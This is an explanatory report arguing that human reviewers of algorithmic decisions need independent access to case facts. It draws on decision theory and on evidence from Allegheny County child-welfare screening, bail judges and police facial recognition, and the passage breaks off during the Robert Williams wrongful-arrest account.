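# Independent access to case facts as a condition of effective AI oversight

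## What a reviewer sees, and the argument that output and explanation are not enough

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. Public authorities, banks, hospitals and employers all use it. The reviewer can accept, change or reject an output. Lawmakers treat human review as a safeguard because automated systems make mistakes, and people lose their income, health or liberty because of some of them. How well the safeguard works depends a good deal on what the reviewer can look at while deciding.

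A benefits office that pays income support might use a system that compares each claimant's declared income with a national register of wages and flags claims that look fraudulent. A reviewer then accepts each flag, which stops the payments and opens an investigation, or rejects it, which closes the matter. Some flags are wrong because the claimant declared all their income, and the reviewer's job is to find these errors.

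The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), sets detailed duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers, which develop these systems and place them on the market, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). A reviewer who is present, trained and free to overrule the system can still fail that test if they lack case facts, meaning evidence about the person or event under decision, such as files, images, records and statements. A reviewer has independent access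 when they can obtain case facts without going through the system's output or its explanation. The argument below is that a reviewer without such access cannot reliably tell wrong outputs from right ones.

### Six levels of access

Offices differ widely in what they put in front of a reviewer. It helps to separate six levels.

| Level | In the benefits office | Wrong flags it can expose |
|---|---|---|
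| 1. Output | "Probable undeclared income", score 0.87 | Few, unless low scores go with wrong flags |
| 2. Explanation | "Main factor: wages from a second employer, March to May" | Flags with a visibly false or irrelevant reason |
| 3. Data the system used | The claimant's line in the wage register; the declared income as typed in | Flags where the system misread correct data |
| 4. Source records behind that data | The employer's payroll return; the signed claim form | Flags due to typing, copying or matching errors |
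| 5. Information the system never had | A bank statement; a letter from the employer; a call to the claimant | Flags due to facts missing from the official data, or false throughout it |
| 6. Later outcome | The investigator's finding; a tribunal's ruling | In principle any wrong flag, but after the decision |

An explanation here is whatever the system, or a tool attached to it, gives as the reason for an output, commonly a list of the inputs that weighed most or a few similar past cases. Independent access starts at the third level, where the reviewer opens the data directly instead of relying on a summary.

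The later outcome provides ground truth, the correct answer for scoring the flag. It comes too late to help that claimant, but a reviewer can learn from such outcomes which kinds of flag tend to be wrong. The record is also incomplete, because the office investigates the flags the reviewer accepted and usually learns nothing more about those the reviewer rejected.

### The same data, or a source with different errors

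Suppose an employer enters the wrong identity number, and another person's wages are recorded in a claimant's register entry. The system flags the claim, and the explanation correctly identifies the wages as the main factor. The reviewer checks the register and finds the wages there. The flag, the explanation and the register all agree, but the flag is wrong. A bank statement showing no such wages would have immediately given the reviewer reason to doubt it.

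So access to the same data the system used is less useful to a reviewer than access to a different source. Suppose that 60 of the office's 100 wrong flags come from false entries in the register and 40 come from the system misreading true entries, for instance by counting a late payment as a new job. A reviewer who reads the register perfectly can find those 40 but will confirm the other 60, with more confidence than before reading it.

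*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) measures this overlap. It treats everything that could be learned about a case as a pool of small cues, of which the person and the AI system each have some. The overlap coefficient is the share of the system's cues that the person already has. At zero, all of the system's information is new to the person; at one, none of it is. For a reviewer, the useful ratio is the share of the reviewer's cues that the system lacked.

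In their medical example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one positive result and 83.1% after two positive results from independent evidence. But if both results rest entirely on the same evidence, the probability stays at 6.5%. People who still conclude that it is 83% mistake agreement between overlapping sources for independent confirmation, an error economists call correlation neglect. The reviewer who finds the wages in the register and writes "confirmed" on the file makes the same error.

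In the model of Amin and colleagues, more information never leaves a perfectly rational person worse off, but a person prone to correlation neglect can do worse with an informative AI signal than without it. This is a mathematical result about normally distributed cues, not a measurement of any office. The model also shows that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI system extracts more from the same pool of data, and shifts when the pool grows or people change where they look. The reviewer's bank statement therefore remains as useful for checking false register entries when a better model uses the same wage register. If the office connects the system to bank data, the flags may well improve, but the statement moves from the fifth level to the third, and the office loses a source whose errors differed from the system's.

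A source's accuracy is thus a poor guide to its value as a check. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure a source's value by how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from it beyond what someone's existing decisions already reflect. They tested the idea on 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with a model's estimate. Two models had nearly equal average errors, 14.3% and 14.5%. One drew on two features that the team had disguised so participants could not interpret them, while the other used only the four features that participants understood. The model with the disguised features cut people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, and the other cut them by 5.96. The difference is small, and the team deliberately created the information gap, so the result supports the principle but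 does not establish a large practical effect.

Guo and colleagues also point out that two signals can be decisive together even if neither is useful alone. Wages paid in May are no sign of fraud, and neither is a benefits claim that began in June. A reviewer needs both dates to see that the claimant was not yet on benefits when the wages arrived. An office that gives reviewers one document at a time, or half of a file, may wrongly conclude that case facts do not help them.

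### The argument, step by step

Call the data that the system used in a case D.

1. The system computes its output from D, and the explanation tool computes its explanation from D and the output. No other fact about the case enters either of them.
2. A reviewer who sees only the output and the explanation has to treat two cases alike whenever both look the same. Any difference in treatment is chance.
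3. The reviewer can therefore reject wrong flags more often than correct ones only if the two tend to come with different outputs or explanations. In symbols, P(wrong | what the reviewer sees) has to vary from case to case.
4. If it does not vary, and every flag on the screen has the same 10% chance of being wrong, then rejections fall on wrong and correct flags at equal rates, however hard the reviewer thinks.
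5. If it does vary, the reviewer can do better than chance, but never better than an ideal reader of D, because the output and the explanation contain no information about the case beyond D.

If some pattern in D identified flags that were more likely wrong than right, a system that made full use of D would not have raised them, assuming the office considers wrong flags and missed cases equally bad. A reviewer who has only D can therefore gain only what the system failed to extract from it. Real systems do fail to make full use of D, sometimes badly, so the reviewer usually gains something. That gain may shrink as systems improve, while errors in D itself remain.

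The fifth step relies on a theorem about comparing sources of information, which the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One source is at least as informative as another if an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with it as with the other in every possible decision problem. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when the second source is a "garbling" of the first, meaning that one could produce it from the first by summarising, leaving parts out or adding noise.

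Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the theorem to AI explanations. They prove that an ideal agent who already has the data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. The proof is short. Once the data and the prediction are fixed, the explanation is fixed too, whatever the truth of the case may be, so seeing it cannot shift the agent's beliefs about that truth. A corollary removes the prediction as well: an agent with all of the system's inputs gains nothing from the output. For the benefits office this gives a ranking:

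nothing ≤ output ≤ output and explanation ≤ data the system used ≤ that data and a further source

Each sign means that an ideal reviewer does no better with what is on the left than with what is on the right. By Blackwell's comparison, this ranking holds however an office weighs the harm of accusing innocent people against the harm of missing fraud.

An explanation ranks above the bare output, and how far above depends on the task. Guo and colleagues estimated the difference for an ideal agent. In a task built from hospital records, where the decision was whether to order a biopsy, all four types of explanation carried far less useful information than the patient data. In a second task, telling deceptive hotel reviews from honest ones, highlighted words alone, or similar examples alone, carried about 40% to 50% of the useful information in the full text. An explanation can therefore be a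 fair substitute for part of the evidence. These estimates are upper limits for a perfect reasoner and don't measure how people perform.

### Counting the errors in 1,000 flags

Let the system raise 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong. With no review at all, the office makes 100 errors.

A reviewer who sees nothing that distinguishes wrong flags from correct ones might still reject 100 flags, assuming that a conscientious reviewer would reject some. On average, ten of those flags will be wrong and 90 will be correct, so the rejections remove ten errors and create 90. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 180.

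If the reviewer has a bank record instead, it exposes 95% of the wrong flags but also makes 5% of the correct flags look wrong. The reviewer follows the record, catching 95 wrong flags, missing five and discarding 45 correct ones, so the total number of errors falls to 50. A flag that the record contradicts is 68% likely to be wrong, compared with about 0.6% for a flag it supports.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures this difference as sensitivity, or d′. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) distinguishes sensitivity from the response criterion. Sensitivity is the ability to tell signal from noise, here wrong flags from correct ones. The response criterion is the point at which a person decides to act, here the general readiness to reject. To compute d′, one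 converts the reviewer's rejection rates for wrong and correct flags into standard deviations of a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. The blind reviewer rejects 10% of both, so d′ is zero. With the bank record, the rates are 95% and 5%, so d′ is 1.64 − (−1.64), or about 3.3.

In the standard model, with two equal bell curves, a source with higher sensitivity (d′) lets the reviewer catch more wrong flags for the same number of correct flags lost, wherever the criterion lies. That source also ranks as more informative in Blackwell's sense.

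The table adds two reviewers whose evidence is worse than the bank record. Their hit and false-alarm rates come from the two classification systems in Douer and Meyer's laboratory. The weaker system had a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, and the stronger had rates of 87% and 13%.

| Review | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags discarded | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every flag | 0 | 0 | 100 |
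| Reject 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Evidence with d′ = 1 | 69 | 279 | 310 |
| Evidence with d′ = 2.3 | 87 | 117 | 130 |
| Bank record, d′ about 3.3 | 95 | 45 | 50 |

The two middle reviewers can do better by rejecting a flag only when the evidence makes it more likely wrong than right. At a sensitivity of 2.3, that leaves about 58 errors, a real improvement. At a sensitivity of 1, it leaves 99, because the evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh the fact that nine in ten flags are correct. An explanation that differs only slightly between correct and wrong flags puts a reviewer in roughly this second position, where sensitivity is above zero but the office gains almost nothing from the reviewer's time.

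The analysis so far weighs the two kinds of mistake equally, which few people would accept when one is a false accusation of fraud. If wrongly pursuing a claimant is w times as bad as dropping a justified case, the reviewer should reject a flag whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + w). At w = 9 the threshold is 10%, which is exactly the average error rate for these flags. If w is higher than 9, a reviewer with no evidence should reject every flag, which amounts to switching off the system. Changing the criterion trades one kind of mistake for the other, and only better information, or better use of it, raises d′.

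It follows that the number of rejections is a poor sign of good review. The blind reviewer overrules the system in 10% of cases and the reviewer with the bank record in 14%, and an auditor who counted overrides would see little difference. Douer and Meyer's own measure of human responsibility has the same limit if one applies it to careless reviewers. It is the share of the uncertainty in a person's choices that remains once one knows the system's output. Somebody who tossed a coin over each flag would get the highest possible score and catch errors only by luck. (The theoretical version of the measure assumes a rational user, which rules the coin-tosser out.)

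A reviewer's own evidence is no help if it is much weaker than the system's and the reviewer gives it too much weight. In a study by Douer and Meyer, sixty students sorted "intact" from "defective" items by the height of a rectangle on a screen, aided by a red or green light from a classification system. Some students saw clear rectangles (d′ of 2.3) and others saw ambiguous ones (d′ of 1). When the second group worked with the better system (d′ of 2.3), their combined d′ was 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Independent access has to give the reviewer evidence good enough to correct the system, and the reviewer needs some idea of how good that evidence is.

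### Where "cannot detect" goes too far

In the steps above, detection depends on whether an error leaves a trace in what the reviewer sees, and in several situations it does. The steps therefore do not support the stronger claim, which people sometimes make, that a reviewer with only the output and explanation cannot detect errors.

A competent person can check some answers with little more than the answer itself. If the output is that a claimant owes €1,240 for four months at €310, anyone can check the multiplication. Similarly, a programmer can run a program to see whether it fails, and a mathematician can find a gap in a proof by reading it. A reviewer cannot check a finding of fraud this way, because whether fraud occurred depends on events outside the office.

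An explanation can also expose an input that is obviously false. If it lists 30 years of employment as the main factor for a claimant aged 22, the reviewer can spot the error without a payroll return. A reviewer can also notice when the explanation contradicts the output, for example when a claim is flagged for undeclared income in March but the explanation lists wages from June. Both checks work only if the explanation accurately reflects what the system did and is more specific than "unusual income pattern".

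Reviewers can also draw on what they already know. Someone who has spent years in the same town may know that the local cannery pays out holiday money every July and that the register records it as a new job. This knowledge came from outside the system, and it lets the reviewer spot an error from an explanation that would otherwise be uninformative. It helps with recurring errors, but not when a single stranger's wages are entered on the wrong line.

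Explanations may do more for a reviewer who also has the data. The proof by Guo, Ustun and Hullman concerns an ideal agent, and they say that real people may fail to extract everything from the data they have. Pointing a reviewer to the one relevant line among 300 saves effort and can raise accuracy, even though the reviewer already had that line. Guo and colleagues disagree here with the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argued in 2024 that explanations help decisions only when they let a person verify the AI system's recommendation. Guo and colleagues answer that an explanation can be useful without revealing the truth of the case, for example by steering people towards better use of private information. For the benefits office the two positions are close, because on either view the gain has to come from an explanation that exposes the answer or from other evidence the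 reviewer can reach.

The first step of the argument can also fail when the tool that writes the explanation searches for new material. If it looks up the second employer and finds that the employer closed in January, for example, the explanation will contain case facts that were not in D. Such a tool can help a great deal, but the reviewer still receives those facts through the system and has no separate way to find out whether the search went wrong.

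A reviewer who sees only the output and explanation can catch errors that are visible on the screen, so "cannot detect" is too strong. The limitation is still serious because the reviewer will miss errors that look exactly like correct outputs, and false source data produces errors of that kind.

### What accounts of effective oversight ask for

Reviewers who have access to the case facts may still not use them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for contrary information or weighing it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a standard description of it, in which people treat the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The paper adds that this bias is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to direct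 attention elsewhere. For example, a reviewer whose last 50 bank statements all supported the flag has little reason to open the next one. The EDPS notes that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system made it, the decision is in effect automated, and cites the term "quasi-automation" for this.

Automation bias and lack of access are separate problems, but both lead a reviewer to approve nearly everything. Training and warnings address the bias but don't help a reviewer who has no statement to open. A warning may even make that reviewer's decisions worse if it prompts more rejections without better grounds, as the blind reviewer's 180 errors show.

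Researchers who try to define effective oversight have made room for knowledge in their definitions. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, propose four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, meaning "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation";
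- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, such as actually wanting to reduce the risk.

The first three together amount to moral responsibility in their view, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. Epistemic access includes understanding what the system is doing, which risks exist, what interventions are possible and what each would lead to. They add that understanding the system's input can be as important as understanding its output, and observe that Article 14(4) does not mention the input. They deliberately leave the amount of knowledge open because contexts differ, and they name explanation tools, training and domain expertise among the ways to improve it. A benefits office could therefore take "sufficient knowledge" to mean having a good dashboard or having the claimant's bank statement.

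Signal detection has become a common way to think about oversight. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a general framework for organising oversight. That framework treats monitoring as a search for cues that a system is going wrong. The search succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly.

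The split is useful because each part can fail alone. In the benefits office, availability fails if reviewers have no right to request bank records. Detection fails if the record is behind four menus and the reviewer has 90 seconds per flag. Interpretation fails if the reviewer sees a transfer from a sister and mistakes it for wages. A study of deepfake videos suggests how much information can be lost through failures of detection and interpretation. Guo and colleagues, in their paper on information complementarities, reanalysed judgments by 5,524 people and found that the AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the decision-relevant information available. People's decisions contained about 15% when they judged alone and only about 30% when they could see the predictions.

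Gaube and colleagues give examples of what has to be available: outputs that deviate from the expected distribution, violations of domain rules, valid confidence estimates, discrepancies between outputs and valid external benchmarks, and signs that the system is working in conditions unlike those of its training. They also mention access to contextual input and output data as a factor that affects availability. The external benchmarks and the input data come close to case facts, and a careful office might read them that way. But most of the list describes the system's behaviour, and the framework does not specify that a person reviewing a single decision should be able to examine the evidence in that case. An office could supply confidence scores, logs, alerts and explanations, train its reviewers to notice and interpret them, and still have nobody able to discover that the wages belonged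 to someone else.

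## Allegheny County child-welfare screening: staff with case records and wrong scores

For more than a year, a software fault caused the child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show staff wrong risk scores. Staff could also open the records behind the scores, so the fault provides real-world evidence on whether effective oversight requires independent access to case facts.

### What staff decide and what they can see

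The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff must investigate reports of abuse, but they can choose whether to investigate reports of a more general risk of harm, according to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). They "screen in" a report to open an investigation, or "screen out" a report to end the matter without one. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most of these reports.

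The score forecasts what may happen to a child after the screening decision. In the first version of the tool, one model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. Another estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened the report in. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

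Staff also know what the caller said and can search the county's records on the family, including earlier welfare involvement and criminal history. The tool computes its score from such records, does not use the call, and gives no explanation. Staff therefore have the score, the data used to compute it, and information from the call that the tool never had.

The order of work matters too. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a caseworker takes the call, searches the records and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the report with the score and makes the final decision.

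The second version of the tool, introduced in 2018, predicts only foster care. In a May 2024 document, Allegheny County DHS said the tool had been in use since 2016. The department's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense, and neither document mentions plans to retire it.

### Wrong scores, correct records

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries were returning zero for nonzero entries. As a result, the model could treat a family with several earlier reports as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether staff could tell when a score was wrong. They compared the score staff had seen with one recalculated later from corrected inputs. Some differences had a more ordinary cause, such as a change in the adult listed as the suspected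 perpetrator. The sample covered 11,802 reports in which staff had seen a score and had a choice.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer analysis by the same three researchers, covers 10,946 reports after the launch. The displayed score was correct in about 22% of them, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. The errors were usually only a few points. The mandatory flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it and appeared wrongly on 41.

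Staff responded differently when the displayed score was wrong. In the 2020 study, among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations of the underscored reports led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the rest. Staff followed displayed mandatory flags in 66% of cases overall, but in 57% of cases where the flag was wrong. They sent reports that should have had the flag to investigation at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

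Someone who sees only the score cannot distinguish between two cases that both scored 13. Score differences of a few points within the 11-to-15 band can hardly explain a 30-point gap in decisions, so staff must have used other information. They had the call and the records, and the records still contained the earlier reports that the tool had read as zero.

### How far the comparison supports the argument

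The fault affected only families with something on file, because a query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing when the true count is zero. The 2022 analysis compared reports with the same recalculated score and adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct.

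If staff had only corrected the error, they would have treated the two groups alike. The families with low displayed scores were probably at greater risk than the correct score indicated. Their odds of an investigation leading to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. Part of the 30-point gap therefore reflects which families the fault affected. But staff could not have learned of the greater risk from the displayed scores, because those were too low.

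The evidence on scores that were too high is weak. If the 57% figure rests on about 41 reports, its margin of error is about 15 points either way, which is larger than the 9-point gap between it and 66%. Fogliato and colleagues also found hints of automation bias in these cases. Staff screened in reports with a wrong flag more often than similar reports without one, and investigations of these families led to services less often. Neither result met the team's threshold for statistical significance.

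Staff may also have given the score little weight, since caseworkers had formed a view before they saw it. But they did not ignore it altogether. After the launch, the share of reports investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose recalculated score warranted a mandatory flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the others.

The recalculated score is what the model should have displayed, not ground truth about the child. A decision to offer services comes closer, but county staff make that decision too, and it exists only for reports they investigated.

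The study's largest limitation is that no staff worked without the records, so it cannot separate the effect of the records from that of the call, or from the experience of staff who had learned to read raw case data before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider continued access to the call and the records a key factor, but they base this judgment on the setting and on talks with county staff. They add that a randomised trial of such errors on real allegations would be unethical.

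The paper also considers what would have happened if the tool had displayed its inputs. Staff could plausibly have either noticed the fault or trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. A screener with the file open would easily see that "Earlier reports: 0" was wrong, but would have no reason to question it otherwise.

### What staff know, and what their overrides change

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied how staff at the office decide when to rely on the tool. Four things influenced their decisions: knowledge of the case beyond what the model captures, beliefs about the tool's limits, pressure from the organisation, and awareness that the tool predicts something other than what staff are trying to decide.

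Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021. In one case, a caller accused a mother of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medication. The tool recommended screening out the call, but the caseworker considered the allegation serious, found an earlier report of the same kind and decided to override the recommendation. In another, a family with a long history of public services received the maximum score of 20. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating. Both overrides were based on a specific fact that the score did not reflect.

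Decisions like these changed which families the county investigated. Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county had automatically investigated every child with a score of 15 or more between August 2016 and May 2018, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 62% of Black children and 53% of white children, a gap of 9 points. Before the tool, the gap was 11 points.

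The direction of these figures is more certain than their exact values. The team's summary, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), takes its numbers from a separate extended analysis. Fogliato and colleagues set the number of automatic investigations equal to the number staff opened, and found gaps of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff.

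A smaller racial gap does not prove better decisions, and the tool was more accurate than staff. Its hypothetical decisions matched later outcomes for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff. The outcomes were removal from home within two years or another report within two months. Several staff members told Cheng and colleagues that these are poor signs of abuse, because feuding parents report each other and children enter foster care for other reasons. These staff members look for immediate danger, such as a home with no food. It is still unclear how well the tool or the staff detect that danger.

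### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city also had information that their algorithm lacked, and most of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law there allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. A report gives them two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and facts that the algorithm does not use, such as details of the charges, homelessness and warnings from a pretrial officer.

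Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct among those released, so raw misconduct rates are misleading. The economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the economists could plot judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extend the line to a judge who released everyone.

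By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than choosing at random whom to release. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To see why, the economists split the judges into a group likely to do worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The economists then built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions using only the data the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests they gained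 something from information outside that data. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the pretrial officer's warnings. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance than the better judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

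These judges had far less information than the Allegheny screeners. They usually decided from the report alone, before speaking to the defendant, the defence lawyer or the prosecutor, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Besides the score, the report contained a few lines of facts, which the judges had little chance to check.

### A test for useful private information

A comparison of accuracy cannot settle whether people hold information that an algorithm lacks, because they may hold it and use it badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that separates the two. Let X be the data available to the algorithm, Y the outcome and Ŷ the person's decision. The test starts from the assumption that Ŷ reveals nothing about Y once X is known, and looks for evidence against it:

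1. Find pairs of cases that have the same X, or nearly the same.
2. Count how many of the person's decisions in these cases turned out wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.

If the person relies only on X, any difference between the two decisions in a pair is due to chance, and swapping them should not increase errors on average. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, the person was using something outside X. The same reasoning applies to two Allegheny reports with the same displayed score.

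The team applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide which of them to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula, estimates the risk from nine inputs such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. It omits whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, a swap would have changed the number of errors in 44. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and discharged the other. In two, they had done the reverse. Without other information, the split should have been about even. Yet simple cut-offs on the score were more accurate overall than the doctors:

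| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors knew something useful but still sent many people to a ward unnecessarily, probably because they thought missing an emergency was much worse than wasting a bed. A hospital that compared only the accuracy figures might replace the doctors with the formula and lose what they learn from patients.

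A positive result does not identify the information or show that the person should have the last word. The test also assumes that decisions do not affect outcomes, which is doubtful in child welfare because an investigation can lead to a child's removal. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose work is meant to affect student outcomes. A positive result there suggests that advisers may be using knowledge missing from administrative data to direct help, but it does not prove that they do so expertly.

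### The objection that extra facts add noise or prejudice

A serious objection to independent access is that more facts give people more material for error and bias, and the bail results support it. Fogliato and colleagues cite further evidence from Kentucky, where Alex Albright found that judges making bail decisions overrode predictions of low and moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

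However, the bail study compares judges with an algorithm, not informed judges with uninformed ones. Every judge had the extra facts, just as every Allegheny screener had the records. Without those facts, the weaker judges would still be free to override the algorithm, but with even less information. The results support limiting discretion more than limiting information. They are also consistent with the claim that access is necessary for catching certain errors, which does not imply that everyone with access will use it well.

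How much case facts help also depends on the kind of error. The screeners had a broken score but the correct inputs, so they could find a wrongly recorded zero by opening the file. The judges were trying to forecast better than a working algorithm, and they could not look up whether a defendant would appear in court the next month. Where a system makes forecasts, access to case facts is most promising for the narrower tasks of checking the inputs and finding a decisive fact that the model lacks, such as a child already in custody.

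An office can also control how reviewers use what they find. Allegheny supervisors had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory flag. A stricter rule would require them to name a fact that the system lacked or misread for every override. This would exclude overrides prompted only by a recent violent case, but not those based on a true but uninformative fact, such as the out-of-state address that misled the weaker judges. The office would have to compare past overrides with what happened afterwards to learn which facts deserve weight. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional factors are relevant, such as a defendant's finances when they set bail.

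## Police facial recognition: matches acted on without other evidence

Allegheny's screeners could open a family's file at their desks, but a detective who receives a name from a facial recognition search usually has to go out and find the facts needed to check the match, such as where the person was on the day of the crime. In several American cases, police skipped that work and arrested the wrong person.

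### How a face search works

An investigator starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical code, or faceprint, and compares it with the faceprints of photos in a database, also called the gallery. It then lists the closest candidates, ranked by a similarity score. The score measures how alike two images are according to the algorithm. It is not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on whether the person in the probe image is in the database.

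Michigan's state police run each probe image through three algorithms, one of their image analysts testified in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023). Two search the state's driving licence photos and mugshots, and each returns either 243 photos or none. The third searches an FBI database and returns either 50 or none. The analyst works down each list from the top, typically covering about 25 photos if the probe is sharp and up to 150 if it is poor. Even when a search succeeds, nearly everyone on the list is the wrong person.

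A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more strangers who look like the culprit. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the face in a probe image to pass for the same person. A search of 1,000 photos would then have about a 1% chance of turning up a lookalike. The system used in St. Louis holds more than 250,000 mugshots, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). A database of 250,000 would contain 2.5 lookalikes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 92%. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the top one is only the closest lookalike. A blurred or half-covered face lets more strangers pass for the culprit because it leaves fewer details to tell people apart.

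### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above, in poor light, without a clear view of his face. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft.

The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and a law school clinic filed for Williams. It is one side's version, and Detroit later settled without admitting liability. But the city's police chief told a public meeting in 2020 that the case involved "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

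In March 2019, Detroit police sent three stills to the state police. The analyst, Jennifer Coulson, chose one, cropped out other people and ran the search. The FBI database returned nothing. A licence photo of Williams came ninth on one of the two state lists. He was not on the other list, which contained 243 photos that a second algorithm had scored as closer to the thief. Coulson testified that she knew this and did nothing about it. According to the complaint, the photo came from an expired licence, and Williams's newer licence photo did not come up as a likely match. Coulson had not checked whether the photo was current, and no protocol required her to look at his other photos.

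She compared the two faces feature by feature and found enough similarities, including the shape of the nostrils and the position of the ears, to name Williams as an investigative lead, meaning someone for the police to investigate further. She could see the similarity scores but said she doesn't use them.

Coulson had the third level of access described earlier, the data the system used, because she could examine the probe and both candidate lists. Nothing in them could show where Williams had been on the day of the theft. The colleague who reviewed her work had even less information, because Coulson sent her the lead report without the candidate lists or comparison notes. The colleague agreed with the report.

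The report Detroit police received carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification or probable cause to arrest. It included no similarity score or other candidates, and the police asked for neither. The detective who took over the case in May 2019 tried and failed to arrange a photo line-up with shop staff, so he used a security consultant instead. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same video as the police. Another detective told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. With the detective in charge standing nearby, she compared six photos with a still she had brought and picked Williams.

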